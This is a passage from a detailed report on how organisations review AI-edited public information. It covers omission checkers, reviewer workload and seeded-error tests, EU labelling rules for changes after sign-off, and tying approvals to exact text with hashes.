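The separate steps detected 39.7% of the omissions that mattered most to patients, while the single prompt detected 58.9%. The separate steps cost about ten times as much for one note, but their flags identified the missing fact, such as an allergy to an antibiotic. The single prompt returned only a low score, so someone still had to find the problem.

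Fox and colleagues also investigated why the lists helped. Giving the model a list but still asking for one overall score produced about a third of the improvement, and asking for a separate verdict on each fact produced the rest. Averaging those verdicts lost much of the benefit, because one missing fact barely changes an average. Complete notes scored 95.3% on average, and notes with an omission scored 92.9%. A publisher should therefore ignore a report that a page is "96% complete". On the invented grant page, that score would mean one of the 26 facts was missing, possibly the tenants' exception.

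Both methods failed almost completely when the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note. Of 57 such notes, the single prompt flagged four and the separate steps flagged none. This would be a problem for the invented page if the AI removed the tenants' exception from the eligibility section but kept "your landlord's written consent, if you rent" in the list of documents. A checker could reasonably mark the exception as present, but a tenant who stopped reading at "for homeowners" would not see it.

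AI may be more useful for drafting the list. In a test on 27 consultations, Fox and colleagues' software found 646 of the 650 facts that people had listed from the same conversations, although its lists were longer. An agency could have AI extract facts from a long regulation and have the colleague correct the result. This would save time but lose some of the benefit of having the colleague think first. A sensible compromise is for the colleague to write the list and then use the AI's to look for gaps. The checker's verdicts should also stay hidden until the colleague has recorded their own, since reviewers tend to look less carefully at whatever a tool hasn't flagged.

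### Why a person still has to decide

A flag from the checker is a good reason to look at a page again, but the lack of one is too little reassurance to justify approving the page. Suppose one AI-edited page in five lacks an important fact, and the checker performs as well as the separate-step method did on clinical notes. About 16% of the pages it passed would still lack one, compared with 20% before the check. With the single prompt, the figure would be about 14%.

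Better models will improve these figures, and both studies used models that are no longer the newest. Deciding which omissions matter is a more lasting difficulty. When Fox and colleagues made their separate-step method flag less important facts too, it detected 59.0% of the notes with omissions but also flagged 35.7% of the complete ones, because good notes leave out minor details. Even the label "critical" was open to dispute. A doctor on the research team graded ten of those facts without seeing the software's grades, and agreed with it on one at first and on six after reconsidering them with more context. An editor who shortens a page makes the same kind of choice, which depends on who will read the page and what they will do with it.

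Accountability is another reason. Naito (2026) argues in *Flow-by-Flow* that an AI checker needs checking too, and that when the person accountable for a text approves it because an unverified checker passed it, they certify something nobody has reviewed. Even a checker whose performance has been measured can't be held accountable to an applicant who loses €6,000, and under the European Commission's guidelines automated review doesn't count as human review. An organisation could still rely on a measured checker for the errors it finds well. Untested human review is also open to the fair criticism that human reviewers are rarely verified either, and most of the doctors in the patient-message experiment missed the planted errors.

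### How organisations describe their reviewers' work

Published accounts of AI-assisted writing often leave out the human review. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, launched a blog called "Claude Explains". Its homepage described Claude as "writing on every topic under the sun", according to Tom's Guide's *I just read Claude’s new blog*. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s new AI-written blog is more of a technical treat* called this "not quite accurate", because human experts and editors worked on Claude's drafts.

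Anthropic's spokesperson described the work of subject experts and editorial teams on Claude's drafts mainly as adding material. They added practical examples, according to Gülen (2025) in *Claude now writes for Anthropic’s blog*, and "insights" and context, according to Tech.co's *Anthropic Discontinues Blog from AI Chatbot Claude*. An expert who adds a good example to a draft may well have checked the rest of it, but the description doesn't establish that anyone did. Most of the posts seem to have been about coding, where a reader would want to know whether someone had run the code.

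Futurism reported that Anthropic removed the blog and its posts after a few weeks without giving a reason. Tech.co cited a source who said the blog had been a pilot for answering customers' requests and meeting marketing goals. The removal is not evidence that the posts contained errors.

The Welsh Government's account of Dylun, its assistant for simplifying web pages, is more specific about checking, while English Wikipedia mainly limits what the AI may change. Of the three, only the Welsh process includes an explicit instruction for the reviewer to look for what the AI removed, though its public description doesn't list the facts to look for.

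## Setting the workload and testing whether review works

The Welsh instruction to look for what the AI removed achieves little if the reviewer has only ten minutes for a page. An organisation can estimate how many hours of review its pages need and test whether its reviewers find the errors.

### From pages to reviewer-days

As an illustration, each of the invented agency's pages contains 25 checkable claims, and comparing each claim with the regulations takes two minutes, or 50 minutes per page. Reading the page from beginning to end takes another ten minutes, so a review takes one hour. If the agency publishes 200 such pages a month and a reviewer can manage five hours of review a day, it needs 40 reviewer-days a month, or about two people who do little else.

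Five hours is more realistic than eight because reviewers also answer questions and attend meetings, and close comparison is tiring. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, includes setting a maximum workload for each shift and giving reviewers no other tasks during oversight work. The ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, advises organisations in *Human review* to give reviewers a manageable caseload. Both documents concern automated decisions about people, but their advice applies equally well to publishing.

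The number of reviewer-days depends heavily on the time per claim. At one minute per claim, the 200 pages would take about 23 reviewer-days, and at three minutes about 57. The agency should therefore time a dozen careful reviews, including finding the right regulation and correcting the text, before it sets a quota.

### Estimating the errors that remain

The number of serious errors that reach readers is roughly:

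pages × serious errors per page × the share missed at each review

Suppose the AI versions contain 0.1 serious errors per page, or 20 in 200 pages. A reviewer who catches 30% of them, close to the rate for the doctors who checked AI-drafted replies, would miss about 14.

| Illustrative arrangement | Calculation | Serious errors published |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 200 × 0.1 | 20 |
| One reviewer who catches 30% | 20 × 0.7 | 14 |
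| A second, independent reviewer who also catches 30% | 14 × 0.7 | 9.8 |
| A second reviewer who trusts the first and catches 10% | 14 × 0.9 | 12.6 |

A full second review would take the agency another 40 reviewer-days a month. It would remove 4.2 errors if the second reviewer worked independently, but only 1.4 if they relied on the first reviewer.

Even 9.8 is optimistic because it assumes that all errors are equally hard to find. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of the easier half of the errors and none of the harder half. The first reviewer still finds six of the 20, but the remaining 14 include all ten hard ones. An equally skilled second reviewer would then leave 11.6 errors, even working independently. A second reviewer with different knowledge might do better.

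Hospitals have struggled to make double-checks independent. Many require two nurses to check a child's medicine, and Westbrook, Li and Raban (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses to find out whether this reduced errors. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of such research, reports that nurses followed the rule more than 90% of the time, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most checks, the first nurse's words or actions influenced the second nurse, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors.

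Even an independent second check may not catch more errors. *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?* (2026) reports a randomised simulation in which independent checks helped experienced nurses find more errors but did not help early-career nurses. The independent checks also took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines. The paper warns of social loafing, where people make less effort because someone else shares the task.

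If the invented agency pays for two reviewers, it should have them work independently. EDPS (2025) calls this a parallel arrangement, in which two people assess the same case without knowing each other's decisions. Each reviewer would mark the fact list alone, and the two would then compare results.

### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

The agency can't tell from ordinary pages whether its reviewers catch 30% or 80% of errors, because nobody knows how many they missed. Seeded errors let it estimate the catch rate. Someone adds known errors to a text, counts how many the reviewer finds, and makes sure none are published.

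Airports already test baggage screeners by using software to add stored images of guns, knives and bombs to X-rays of passengers' bags. The software records whether the screener spots each one and gives feedback. This also gives screeners practice, since real weapons are rare in baggage. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these images. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

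In the invented agency, an editor could copy an AI version and add two errors to the copy, perhaps by changing a deadline and deleting an exception. The reviewer would receive the copy in the normal queue. The editor would then count how many of the errors the reviewer had corrected, show the reviewer the answers and delete the copy. Another person would review the real page, which would never contain the added errors. Ten test pages a month would take ten hours of review, or two reviewer-days, plus the time to prepare them.

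The main danger is that someone publishes a test copy by mistake. The agency should keep test copies in a system that can't publish, or have its publishing software block any version marked as a test. Before the real page goes out, someone should use a diff to compare it with the clean version, since a search for false wording would not reveal a deleted exception. The EDPS checklist includes such tests only where they don't harm the reviewers' performance or affect members of the public. An agency that can't guarantee this should use pages it doesn't intend to publish.

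Seeded errors also need to resemble real ones. Screeners judged that 34% of the airport images looked wrong or showed an unlikely situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. People who learn to recognise fakes can score well without getting better at finding real weapons. Litvak, who planted errors in psychology papers to test AI checkers, acknowledges that nobody knows how the mix of planted errors compares with the mix in real papers. The agency could reuse mistakes its AI tool has made, but these wouldn't include any kind of mistake that nobody has caught yet.

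The editor should record false alarms too, since a reviewer who objected to every sentence would catch every error. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of the share of errors reviewers catch. If the agency's reviewers catch 12 of 20 seeded errors, their measured catch rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval is roughly 39% to 78%. With 20 real errors a month, about 12 would be published at the lower rate and about four at the higher. Catching 60 of 100 would narrow the interval to roughly 50–69%. Even that interval is a little too narrow if many of the errors come from the same page or the same reviewer, because such results tend to be similar. The agency should pool several months of results for the whole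 team, and it should not rank a reviewer who caught 12 of 20 below one who caught 14.

Reviewers may reasonably object that secret tests feel like traps. A colleague who suspects that the official's draft contains planted mistakes may trust the official less, or spend the hour hunting for tricks instead of reading as an applicant would. The agency can reduce resentment by announcing that it runs tests, without saying when, and by agreeing in advance how it will use the scores. It should treat a low score first as a sign of too little time or poor source material. The EDPS similarly argues that a failure should prompt the organization to investigate the whole system, so that the reviewer does not become a scapegoat.

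Reviewers who know about the tests may be more careful, which is good for readers, but the measured catch rate may then hold only while the tests continue. The agency will also have to choose its own target. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the lack of a clear standard for "effective" oversight as an unsolved problem.

### Cheaper signals and how they mislead

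Publishing software already records some signs of superficial review, such as the time a reviewer spends on a page. This time is useful mainly for identifying reviews that were too short. A reviewer who approves the grant page in two minutes cannot have compared its 25 claims with the regulations. An hour on the page is much weaker evidence of a careful review, because the reviewer may have left it open while doing something else.

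Faster review can also be a good or bad sign. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that set out a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

Reviewers' confidence is generally a poor guide to whether their review worked. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise an AI agent that wrote computer code. Some of the code had defects that caused no visible failure, and people often missed these while feeling highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others misread evidence of it. A log would have shown plenty of activity even when they missed the defect.

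Rejection rates are hard to interpret without knowing how many errors there were to find. If the invented agency's 20 errors fell on 20 different pages, a perfect reviewer would approve 180 of the 200 pages unchanged (90%), and a reviewer who caught 30% of the errors would approve 194 (97%). Neither rate looks alarming. The EDPS describes the same ambiguity in Spain, where police officers followed a domestic-violence risk tool's recommendation in 95% of cases. The tool may have been right that often, or the officers may have stopped judging for themselves.

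Managers can also distort the rate. At Polish job centres, some local managers discouraged or prohibited staff from overriding a system that sorted unemployed people into categories. A target for rejections would inflate the rate instead, because reviewers could meet it by changing a few adjectives.

Corrections after publication include only the errors that someone noticed and reported. A tenant who reads "for homeowners" and gives up is unlikely to report the mistake. The number of corrections may also rise for a good reason, such as a new link for reporting mistakes.

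These signals are still worth collecting because they help an organisation decide which reviews to check. If a team approves long pages within minutes and never comments or changes anything, an expert should recheck a sample of its pages.

### What happens when output doubles

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output by counting accepted pull requests (proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests in a study of 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

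The average active developer went from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month. The company's total grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Some human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
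| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but silently approved roughly twice as many as before. Almost all the lost human review was therefore review that left a comment. A silent approval can follow careful reading, but it seems unlikely that reviewers with twice the work read everything as closely as before.

Yet the share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise. Much of the lost review may have been unnecessary, or the automated review may have replaced it well. He and colleagues take the result as evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but they can't rule out slower damage. A reversal happens only after someone notices a defect and chooses to undo the change, and the measure doesn't capture software failures or code that becomes harder to maintain.

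Publishers have less reason to be reassured. Programmers can run automated tests on code before its release, and faulty code often fails visibly afterwards, but a web page with the wrong deadline still loads normally. Academic publishing is a closer comparison. Naito cites an estimate that about one in 20 papers accepted in 2025 at two computer-science conferences, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, contained at least two references that an AI had probably invented. All of these papers had passed peer review, which the European Commission's guidelines treat as a model of human review.

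### Editing effort and checking effort

AI drafts can also add to the workload they are meant to reduce. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), a Dartmouth analysis of AI-drafted replies to patients, used a language model to compare each draft with a clinician's own reply and count how much the clinician could keep and how much they would have to delete or add. The study used almost all of its 146,000 conversations for training and tested the models on sets of 100 to 300 messages.

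Seegmiller and colleagues found that, on 100 partly synthetic messages, the best commercial model's drafts would have cut the editing by 26%. About four-fifths of the drafted text did not match the clinician's reply, so the clinician would have had to delete it. But using one clinician's reply as the draft for another would have cut the editing by only 24%. Much of the editing therefore reflects differences in clinicians' judgement and style, and a busy doctor might leave some of the mismatched text in place.

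*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the computer logs of 75 health workers in New York, who used 19.4% of the drafts they saw. NYU Stern's *Research Highlights* reports a median response time of 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without one. In many cases, the time spent reading, editing or ignoring drafts cancelled out the saving. The system drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that never received an answer.

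For a publisher, editing time leaves out the largest part of the work, which is checking claims. A draft that needs no changes still has 25 claims to check, so the colleague would need most of the hour even if the AI tool produced a perfect grant page.

### When there are too few reviewers

Suppose the invented agency publishes 200 pages a month and each needs an hour of review, but its only reviewer has 100 hours. The easiest response is to keep publishing 200 pages and allow half an hour for each. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, targets for the number of notices led many staff to process them without proper review, according to the EDPS. An agency that halves the review time without admitting that the review has changed also risks approving pages without proper review.

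Publishing less is the most dependable alternative because it leaves reviewers fewer summaries and translations to check. The agency could merge pages that repeat each other, delay those with no deadline and switch off automatic summaries that few people read.

The agency could also restrict what the AI may change. If the tool only proposed corrections to a page that a person had already checked in full, a reviewer might have five changes to examine instead of 25 claims. At two minutes per change plus ten minutes' reading, each page would take 20 minutes, and 200 pages would take about 13 reviewer-days. But the agency would lose the benefit of plain-language rewriting on pages that badly need it.

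Sorting pages by risk lets the agency keep some rewriting, but it works only if staff can predict where serious errors will occur or do the most harm. Suppose the 200 pages contain 20 errors, and a full review catches 60% of errors while a half-length one catches 30%. Half-length reviews of all 200 pages would leave 14 errors. Full reviews of 100 pages chosen at random would also leave 14, four on the reviewed pages and ten on the others. If the agency could pick 100 pages that contained 15 of the errors, full reviews of those pages would leave 11 errors in total.

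How much review a page gets should depend on what it asks readers to do. Any page with an eligibility condition, a deadline, an amount of money or a safety instruction should get a full review, even if it looks like a routine news item. The level of review should also depend on how many people read the page and how soon someone would notice a mistake.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) offers a simple model for deciding when checking is worth the time. Checking is worthwhile if the share of drafts containing an error is above a threshold, which is the average time needed to find an error divided by the extra time needed to deal with it after publication rather than before. If finding an error takes five minutes, fixing it before publication takes ten and dealing with it afterwards takes 600, the threshold is 5 ÷ (600 − 10), so the agency should check the drafts if more than about 0.85%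 of them contain an error. If dealing with the error afterwards took only an hour, the threshold would be 10%.

An organisation needs evidence that a tool is accurate before it stops checking the tool's drafts. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.85%, the agency would need 352 audited drafts in a row without an error. For the 10% threshold it would need 29. In Lijo's model, underestimating a tool's error rate tenfold can waste as much as 33.5 minutes per draft, while overestimating it tenfold wastes about seven. Doubtful pages should therefore get a full review. The model counts only minutes, so the agency would have to decide separately how to weigh a tenant's lost grant.

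The agency should also audit a random sample of the pages that get little or no review. The EDPS checklist mentions 10% as a possible rate. If the audit found a wrong deadline on a page the agency had judged harmless, the agency would know that its sorting had failed. But an audit after publication comes too late for anyone who has already acted on the page, and the agency still can't be certain about the other 90%.

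The last option is to publish the text with a label, as EU law allows for AI text that has had no human review. All 20 errors in the illustrative calculation would then reach readers. The agency could add a warning that nobody has checked the text and link to the approved page. That might be acceptable for a translated news item about a new office, but an applicant who can read only the translation of the grant page cannot check it against the original.

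## Handling changes made after sign-off

Even a full review covers only the wording that the reviewer read. In the invented heating-grant case, the head of unit approved one exact set of words, dates and amounts. Speaking of approving "the grant page" can obscure this, because the page keeps its name and web address through every edit. If someone changes "must" to "should" an hour later, readers will find text at that address that nobody has approved.

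A person can change content after sign-off, for example by deleting a sentence to fit a box on the page. AI makes these changes more common because producing another version for another channel takes almost no effort.

### Where AI alters approved text

AI tools can change what readers see at any of these steps, even if everyone did good work before sign-off.

| Step after sign-off | What AI may do | Possible error on the invented grant page |
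|---|---|---|
| Production formatting | Turn sentences into lists, tidy capitals and punctuation | "You must own the home and live in it" becomes two bullets, and either one seems to be enough |
| Headline | Write a shorter or livelier title | "Get €6,000 for your new heating" |
| Summary | Reduce the page to two sentences | "For homeowners", with no mention of tenants |
| Search description | Write the lines under the page's link in search results | The deadline from last year's page |
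| Translation | Produce the page in other languages | "If your landlord agrees in writing" becomes "if your landlord agrees" |
| Accessibility version | Describe images, or write an easy-read version for people with learning disabilities | The 14-day limit after a breakdown disappears |
| Scheduled update | Replace dates and amounts each January | The deadline changes at the top of the page but not in the list of documents |

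Locking the approved page would prevent only some of these errors, because summaries, search descriptions, translations and easy-read versions are new texts that appear beside the page or instead of it. Many readers can therefore see something other than what the head of unit approved, even if the page itself hasn't changed.

The law treats some very short texts differently. Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers of AI systems need not put machine-readable marks on image captions or alt text, the image descriptions that blind readers hear. But a publisher's duty to label depends on whether the text materially communicates knowledge, opinions or facts, as "Heating grants for homeowners" does and a button that reads "Apply" does not. If AI writes an informative line like the first and nobody reviews it, signatories of the code of practice by Bontcheva and colleagues must still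 disclose that they used AI. Where a label would make a brief phrase hard to read, they may put the notice next to it or at the start of a session in an app.

### Paragraph 136 and its two sentences

Paragraph 136 of the Commission's guidelines covers AI changes after sign-off, but its two sentences don't quite match. Under the first, if AI modifies, supplements or reformulates content after editorial sign-off, the publisher must treat the result as AI-generated or manipulated. Under the second, any "substantive AI intervention" after the review or editorial control ends the exception from labelling.

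Taken alone, the opening sentence would cover an AI tool adding a missing comma, but the conclusion would not. The two are consistent if the opening sentence determines whether the labelling rule applies to the text at all, and the conclusion determines whether the earlier review still exempts the publisher from it. A human-written page with an AI-added comma would then fall under the rule but need no label, because the earlier review would still cover it.

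Two law firms also use the narrower test. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* states that "material" AI intervention after sign-off ends the exception, and William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published* states the same of "substantive" intervention. Their agreement gives publishers some reassurance, but it wouldn't bind a regulator or a court.

The guidelines don't define "substantive". It could refer to facts, since human review means examining a text's substance. But the guidelines also use the word for changes that affect meaning, style or intent when they explain where standard editing ends. If an AI tool made the invented page friendlier after sign-off and left every condition intact, it would change the style but no facts, so the agency could not be sure that the exception still applied.

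The sentences also differ on timing, since one refers to sign-off and the other to the review or editorial control. In the invented agency, the colleague might review the page on Tuesday, an AI tool might polish it on Wednesday, and the head of unit might sign it on Thursday without rereading it. The page would then have changed after the review but before sign-off. If the polishing was substantive, the agency would probably lose the exception, because signing a text without examining it doesn't count as editorial control.

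Paragraph 136 applies only to AI. It doesn't cover a web editor who deletes the tenants' exception by hand, or a simple script that cuts every description at 150 characters. Either change would mislead a tenant just as much, so an organisation should check every change made after sign-off, whether a person or software made it.

The paragraph does not explain how a publisher can regain the exception, but a new review should meet the Act's conditions. The Commission's favourable examples include a reviewed AI translation, which necessarily comes after the original article.

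It is less clear whether one AI-written paragraph affects the rest of the page. The code allows partial labels, so the invented agency could probably label only the new paragraph. That would be unwise if the paragraph redefined "tenant", because the new definition would change the meaning of sentences without labels.

Pages published before 2 August 2026 need no label. If AI rewrites part of such a page after that date, the agency should assume that the rule applies to the update, because it is publishing newly manipulated text.

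### What changed between the draft and the final guidelines

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*, published for consultation in May 2026, ruled out superficial checks and cursory approval but contained nothing like paragraph 136. The final version tightened the exception by adding the passage on later changes, making fact-checking a minimum requirement and ruling out automated review. Comparing the two versions doesn't show what the Commission meant by "substantive".

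The Commission loosened the rules on translation, at least for providers. The draft listed AI translations alongside summaries as changes of meaning that providers had to mark, but the final version treats translation as standard editing. The draft also had no example of a reviewed translation that publishers need not label, so the inconsistency about translation in the final guidelines arose during the revision. The Commission probably wanted to spare the makers of translation tools the marking requirement, not to excuse publishers from checking the results, though this is an inference from two lists of examples.

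| What happens after sign-off | Does the exception still apply? | How certain is this? |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes a summary that nobody reviews | No | The guidelines are explicit |
| AI corrects a typing error | Probably | It depends on "substantive" being the test |
| AI changes the style but no facts | Unclear | The guidelines don't define "substantive" |
| AI translates the page and nobody reviews it | Safer to assume not | The examples conflict |
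| AI rewrites a section and a competent person reviews it | Almost certainly | It follows from the Act's wording, though paragraph 136 doesn't mention it |
| A person rewrites a sentence by hand | Yes | Paragraph 136 covers only AI |

Even the explicit answers come from guidelines that do not bind the courts.

### The Journal of Human Evolution dispute

In December 2024, all but one member of the editorial board of the Journal of Human Evolution resigned. One of their complaints was that the journal's publisher, Elsevier, had changed text after the editors accepted it. In a statement quoted by Retraction Watch, a website that covers problems in scientific publishing, they alleged that Elsevier had started using AI in production in autumn 2023 without consulting or informing them.

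According to the editors, this produced proofs (the typeset pages that authors check before publication) without capitals on the names of countries, sites and geological epochs, or italics on the names of genera and species. Production had undone the correct formatting that the handling editors had already applied. The editors said the problem took six months of persistence to resolve, and that AI processing still regularly changed the meaning and formatting of manuscripts.

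Elsevier replied in January 2025 that it did not use AI in its production processes, according to Retraction Watch's *Elsevier denies AI use in response to evolution journal board resignations*. Its spokesperson said that the journal had tried a production workflow that "inadvertently introduced the formatting errors", and that Elsevier had returned to the previous workflow in 2024, after the editors complained.

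Both sides accept that production introduced errors into papers the editors had approved, and the dates roughly fit, since six months from autumn 2023 is spring 2024. They disagree about whether AI was involved and whether the problem continued. Elsevier's reply concerns formatting and doesn't address the claim about changes of meaning.

Whichever account is right, the editors' acceptance did not protect the text. An automatic comparison of the first proof with the accepted paper would have exposed the missing capitals immediately, whether a language model or an ordinary script had removed them. A check required only for AI edits would have left the two sides arguing over whether it applied.

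The dispute also shows that formatting changes can do harm. In a paper on human evolution, *Pan* is the genus of chimpanzees and bonobos, and removing the capital and italics turns it into the ordinary word for a cooking pan.

### Tying an approval to the exact text

Software teams faced this problem before publishers did. A programmer proposes a change to the code, a colleague approves it, and the system merges it into the main product. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* recommends cancelling the approval if new code arrives before the merge. Otherwise, a developer can get approval and then add something different, or an attacker can insert dangerous code at the last moment. GitLab, a system that manages such changes, removes approvals in this situation by default, according to the *Merge request approval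 settings* page of its manual.

A publisher can do the same with a hash, a short fingerprint that software calculates from a text. The widely used SHA-256 method produces 64 characters whether the text is a sentence or a whole book. The same text always has the same hash, and changing one comma produces a completely different one. In the invented agency, the procedure could work as follows.

1. When the head of unit signs off a text, the software stores its hash with the approval.
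2. At the moment of publication, the software calculates the hash of the text that readers are about to receive.
3. If the two hashes match, the text goes out.
4. If they differ, the software withdraws the approval and stops publication.
5. If the only differences are on a short list of mechanical changes, the software renews the approval and records why.
6. For any other difference, the software sends the reviewer a diff between the approved text and the new one.

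The timing in step 2 matters. In GitLab's *Approved merge request can introduce extra unverified changes without requiring a re-approve*, a user reported that an old approval stayed visible for a few seconds after new code arrived, and that the merge button still worked. An automatic publishing system could publish an unreviewed change in that time. The agency's software should therefore compare the hashes as part of publishing, rather than rely on a separate process to cancel old approvals in time.

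The agency should include the title, body, image descriptions and amounts in the hash, but leave out menus and advertisements, which would cause constant false alarms. If the page takes the figure of €6,000 from a separate database, someone could change the figure without editing the page, so the software should calculate the hash after assembling the complete text.

An organisation that keeps a full copy of each approved text could compare the texts directly, and it needs that copy for the diff anyway. But a hash fits on one line of the approval record, and a separate system, such as the agency's app, can use it to check a text without storing the approved copy. A matching hash proves only that the text is the approved one, which may still contain errors the reviewer missed.

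A hash also can't show that a text has become outdated, as when regulations change but the page doesn't. Software development offers a partial remedy here too. GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) describes how the code-hosting service began to cancel approvals when the code that a proposed change builds on was altered, as well as when the proposed change itself was.

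The invented agency could likewise store a hash of each approved translation and a hash of its source page. When the source page changes, the translation loses its approval, even if the translation itself has not changed. For the source page, the agency could record which version of the regulations the reviewer used and set an expiry date for the approval.

In the same update, GitHub began counting an approval only towards the proposal it was given for. Previously, the system could combine approvals from separate proposals and merge code even though no single proposal had enough. In publishing, approval of the grant page should never count as approval of its summary, even if every sentence in the summary comes from the page, because leaving out the other sentences can mislead readers.

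### Which changes can pass without a new review

Cancelling approvals too readily can make reviewers less careful. GitLab's *Smarter approval resets in merge requests* describes programmers who had to seek approval again after routine updates, "even when functionally nothing has changed". Reviewers who receive many pointless requests will probably start to approve them unread, and a dangerous change could get through.

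Gerrit, another tool for reviewing code, carries an approval over to a new version only if the change meets a condition the project set in advance. GitLab gives each set of changes a fingerprint and uses it to check whether a new version contains anything new.

For the invented agency, the list of permitted changes could include:

- new line breaks within a paragraph, to fit the width of a screen
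- a different font or text size
- conversion to another file format that preserves every character and heading
- the site's standard header and footer

Software must be able to confirm that only the permitted changes were made. One method is to apply those changes to the approved text automatically and check that the result matches the new version exactly. GitHub introduced a similar rule in 2023 for programmers who merged code on their own computers. It now accepts their merge only if the contents match those of the merge GitHub generates itself. Before that, someone could add unreviewed code during the merge.

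Spelling corrections made after sign-off should go back to a person, even though the EU guidelines count them as standard editing. A tool that changes "now" to "not" in "the grant is now available to tenants" has changed only one letter but reversed the meaning. Changes to capitals, list structure and number formats should also go back to a person, and so should any shortening. An AI tool should not decide whether a change is mechanical, because its judgement would then need checking too.

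These requests should take little time if the diffs are short. If each of the invented agency's 200 monthly pages had three small changes, and each change took two minutes to check, the checks would take 20 hours a month. At five hours a day, that is four reviewer-days, compared with 40 for the original reviews. If the figure were much higher, the agency should look for the tool that keeps altering approved text and switch it off.

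### A summary that loses an exception

In the invented case, the colleague has reviewed the corrected grant page and this summary, and the head of unit has signed off both:

> Grants of up to €6,000 for homeowners and some tenants who replace an oil boiler. Apply before work starts.

The summary has 107 characters, but the agency's app allows only 90. An AI tool therefore shortens it to 83:

> Homeowners can get up to €6,000 to replace an oil boiler. Apply before work starts.

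Every statement in the shorter version is true, but a tenant who read it would conclude that the grant was for other people.

The comparison of hashes doesn't depend on anyone noticing this. The new text has a different hash, and shortening isn't on the list of permitted changes, so the app keeps the summary off the screen and shows only the page's approved title. The colleague receives a diff in which "and some tenants" is crossed out. Because the colleague marked the tenants' exception on the fact list as something no summary may hide, the decision takes a minute. The colleague writes a replacement by hand:

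> Up to €6,000 to replace an oil boiler, for owners and some tenants. Apply first.

This has 80 characters. The head of unit approves it, the software stores its hash, and the app publishes it.

The design has a weakness if the agency's software checks texts only when they leave its own system, because another company's app may shorten them afterward. The agency would then have to require the app's developer to run the same comparison, or supply a summary short enough that the app doesn't need to shorten it.

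### Rechecking the change or the whole text

The colleague could judge the shortened summary from the diff because the text was two sentences long. On a longer page, a reviewer who reads only the diff can miss problems in the sentences that did not change. In a hypothetical update, the agency moves the application deadline from 31 March to 30 April and corrects the date in the opening paragraph. The diff shows this accurate change, but not that the list of documents still gives the old date.

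Before approving a change to one fact, the reviewer can use the fact list to search the page for every place that states or depends on that fact. Reviewing only the change is then reasonable if it affects one or two facts, a person has already approved the surrounding text in full, and the reviewer knows the page.

The agency should have someone review the whole text again if:

- AI has regenerated a section instead of proposing separate edits
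- the order of the sections or the headings has changed
- the regulations behind the page have changed in more than one respect
- the new reviewer has neither reviewed the page before nor received its fact list
- the page has had ten small changes since its last full review

The number ten is arbitrary but the agency needs some limit because damage can build up over repeated AI edits, as it did in the DELEGATE-52 benchmark.

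When a text changes after several people have approved it, they need not all approve it again. GitLab has a setting that cancels a specialist's approval only if the files they are responsible for have changed. If an AI tool changed only the invented page's section on energy certificates, the agency could return that section to the engineer who checked it and keep the lawyer's approval of the eligibility rules. This works less well for prose than for code. A new definition of "home" in the engineer's section could change who is eligible, so the person who sends out the diffs has to think about which other sections a change affects.

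Whoever made a change should not be the only person to approve it. By default, GitLab prevents authors from approving their own proposals, and an organisation can extend the rule to anyone who has added changes. According to GitLab's manual, however, if another person reworks the history of a proposal, the system may record that person as the source of the changes, and the original contributor may then be able to approve them. A publishing system could have a similar problem if a web editor pastes an AI tool's text into a page and the system records only the editor.

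### Urgent corrections

A strict rule can also keep a known error online. In a hypothetical case, the agency learns on a Saturday morning that its page gives a deadline that is a month too late. About 2,000 people read the page each day, so waiting until Monday morning would expose roughly 4,000 more to the mistake.

Often the fastest safe response is to remove the wrong sentence or return to an earlier approved version. The software already has the earlier version's hash, so it can publish that version without a new approval. But someone should check that the older version doesn't bring back an outdated amount or a broken link.

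If readers need new wording at once, an authorised person can write the sentence by hand, have a second person read the diff by phone, and publish it with a full review to follow on Monday. They should change only the faulty passage and, as with other corrections after a review, not use AI to rewrite it. Correcting the text by hand doesn't affect the exception from labelling.

The summary and translations need attention at the same time as the main page, or the wrong deadline may remain online in several languages. Storing the source page's hash with each translation partly solves this, because the software can immediately detect which translations are out of date and replace them with a notice. If an urgent correction has to appear in a language that nobody on duty can read, the agency could publish a labelled AI translation and have a competent person review it as soon as possible.

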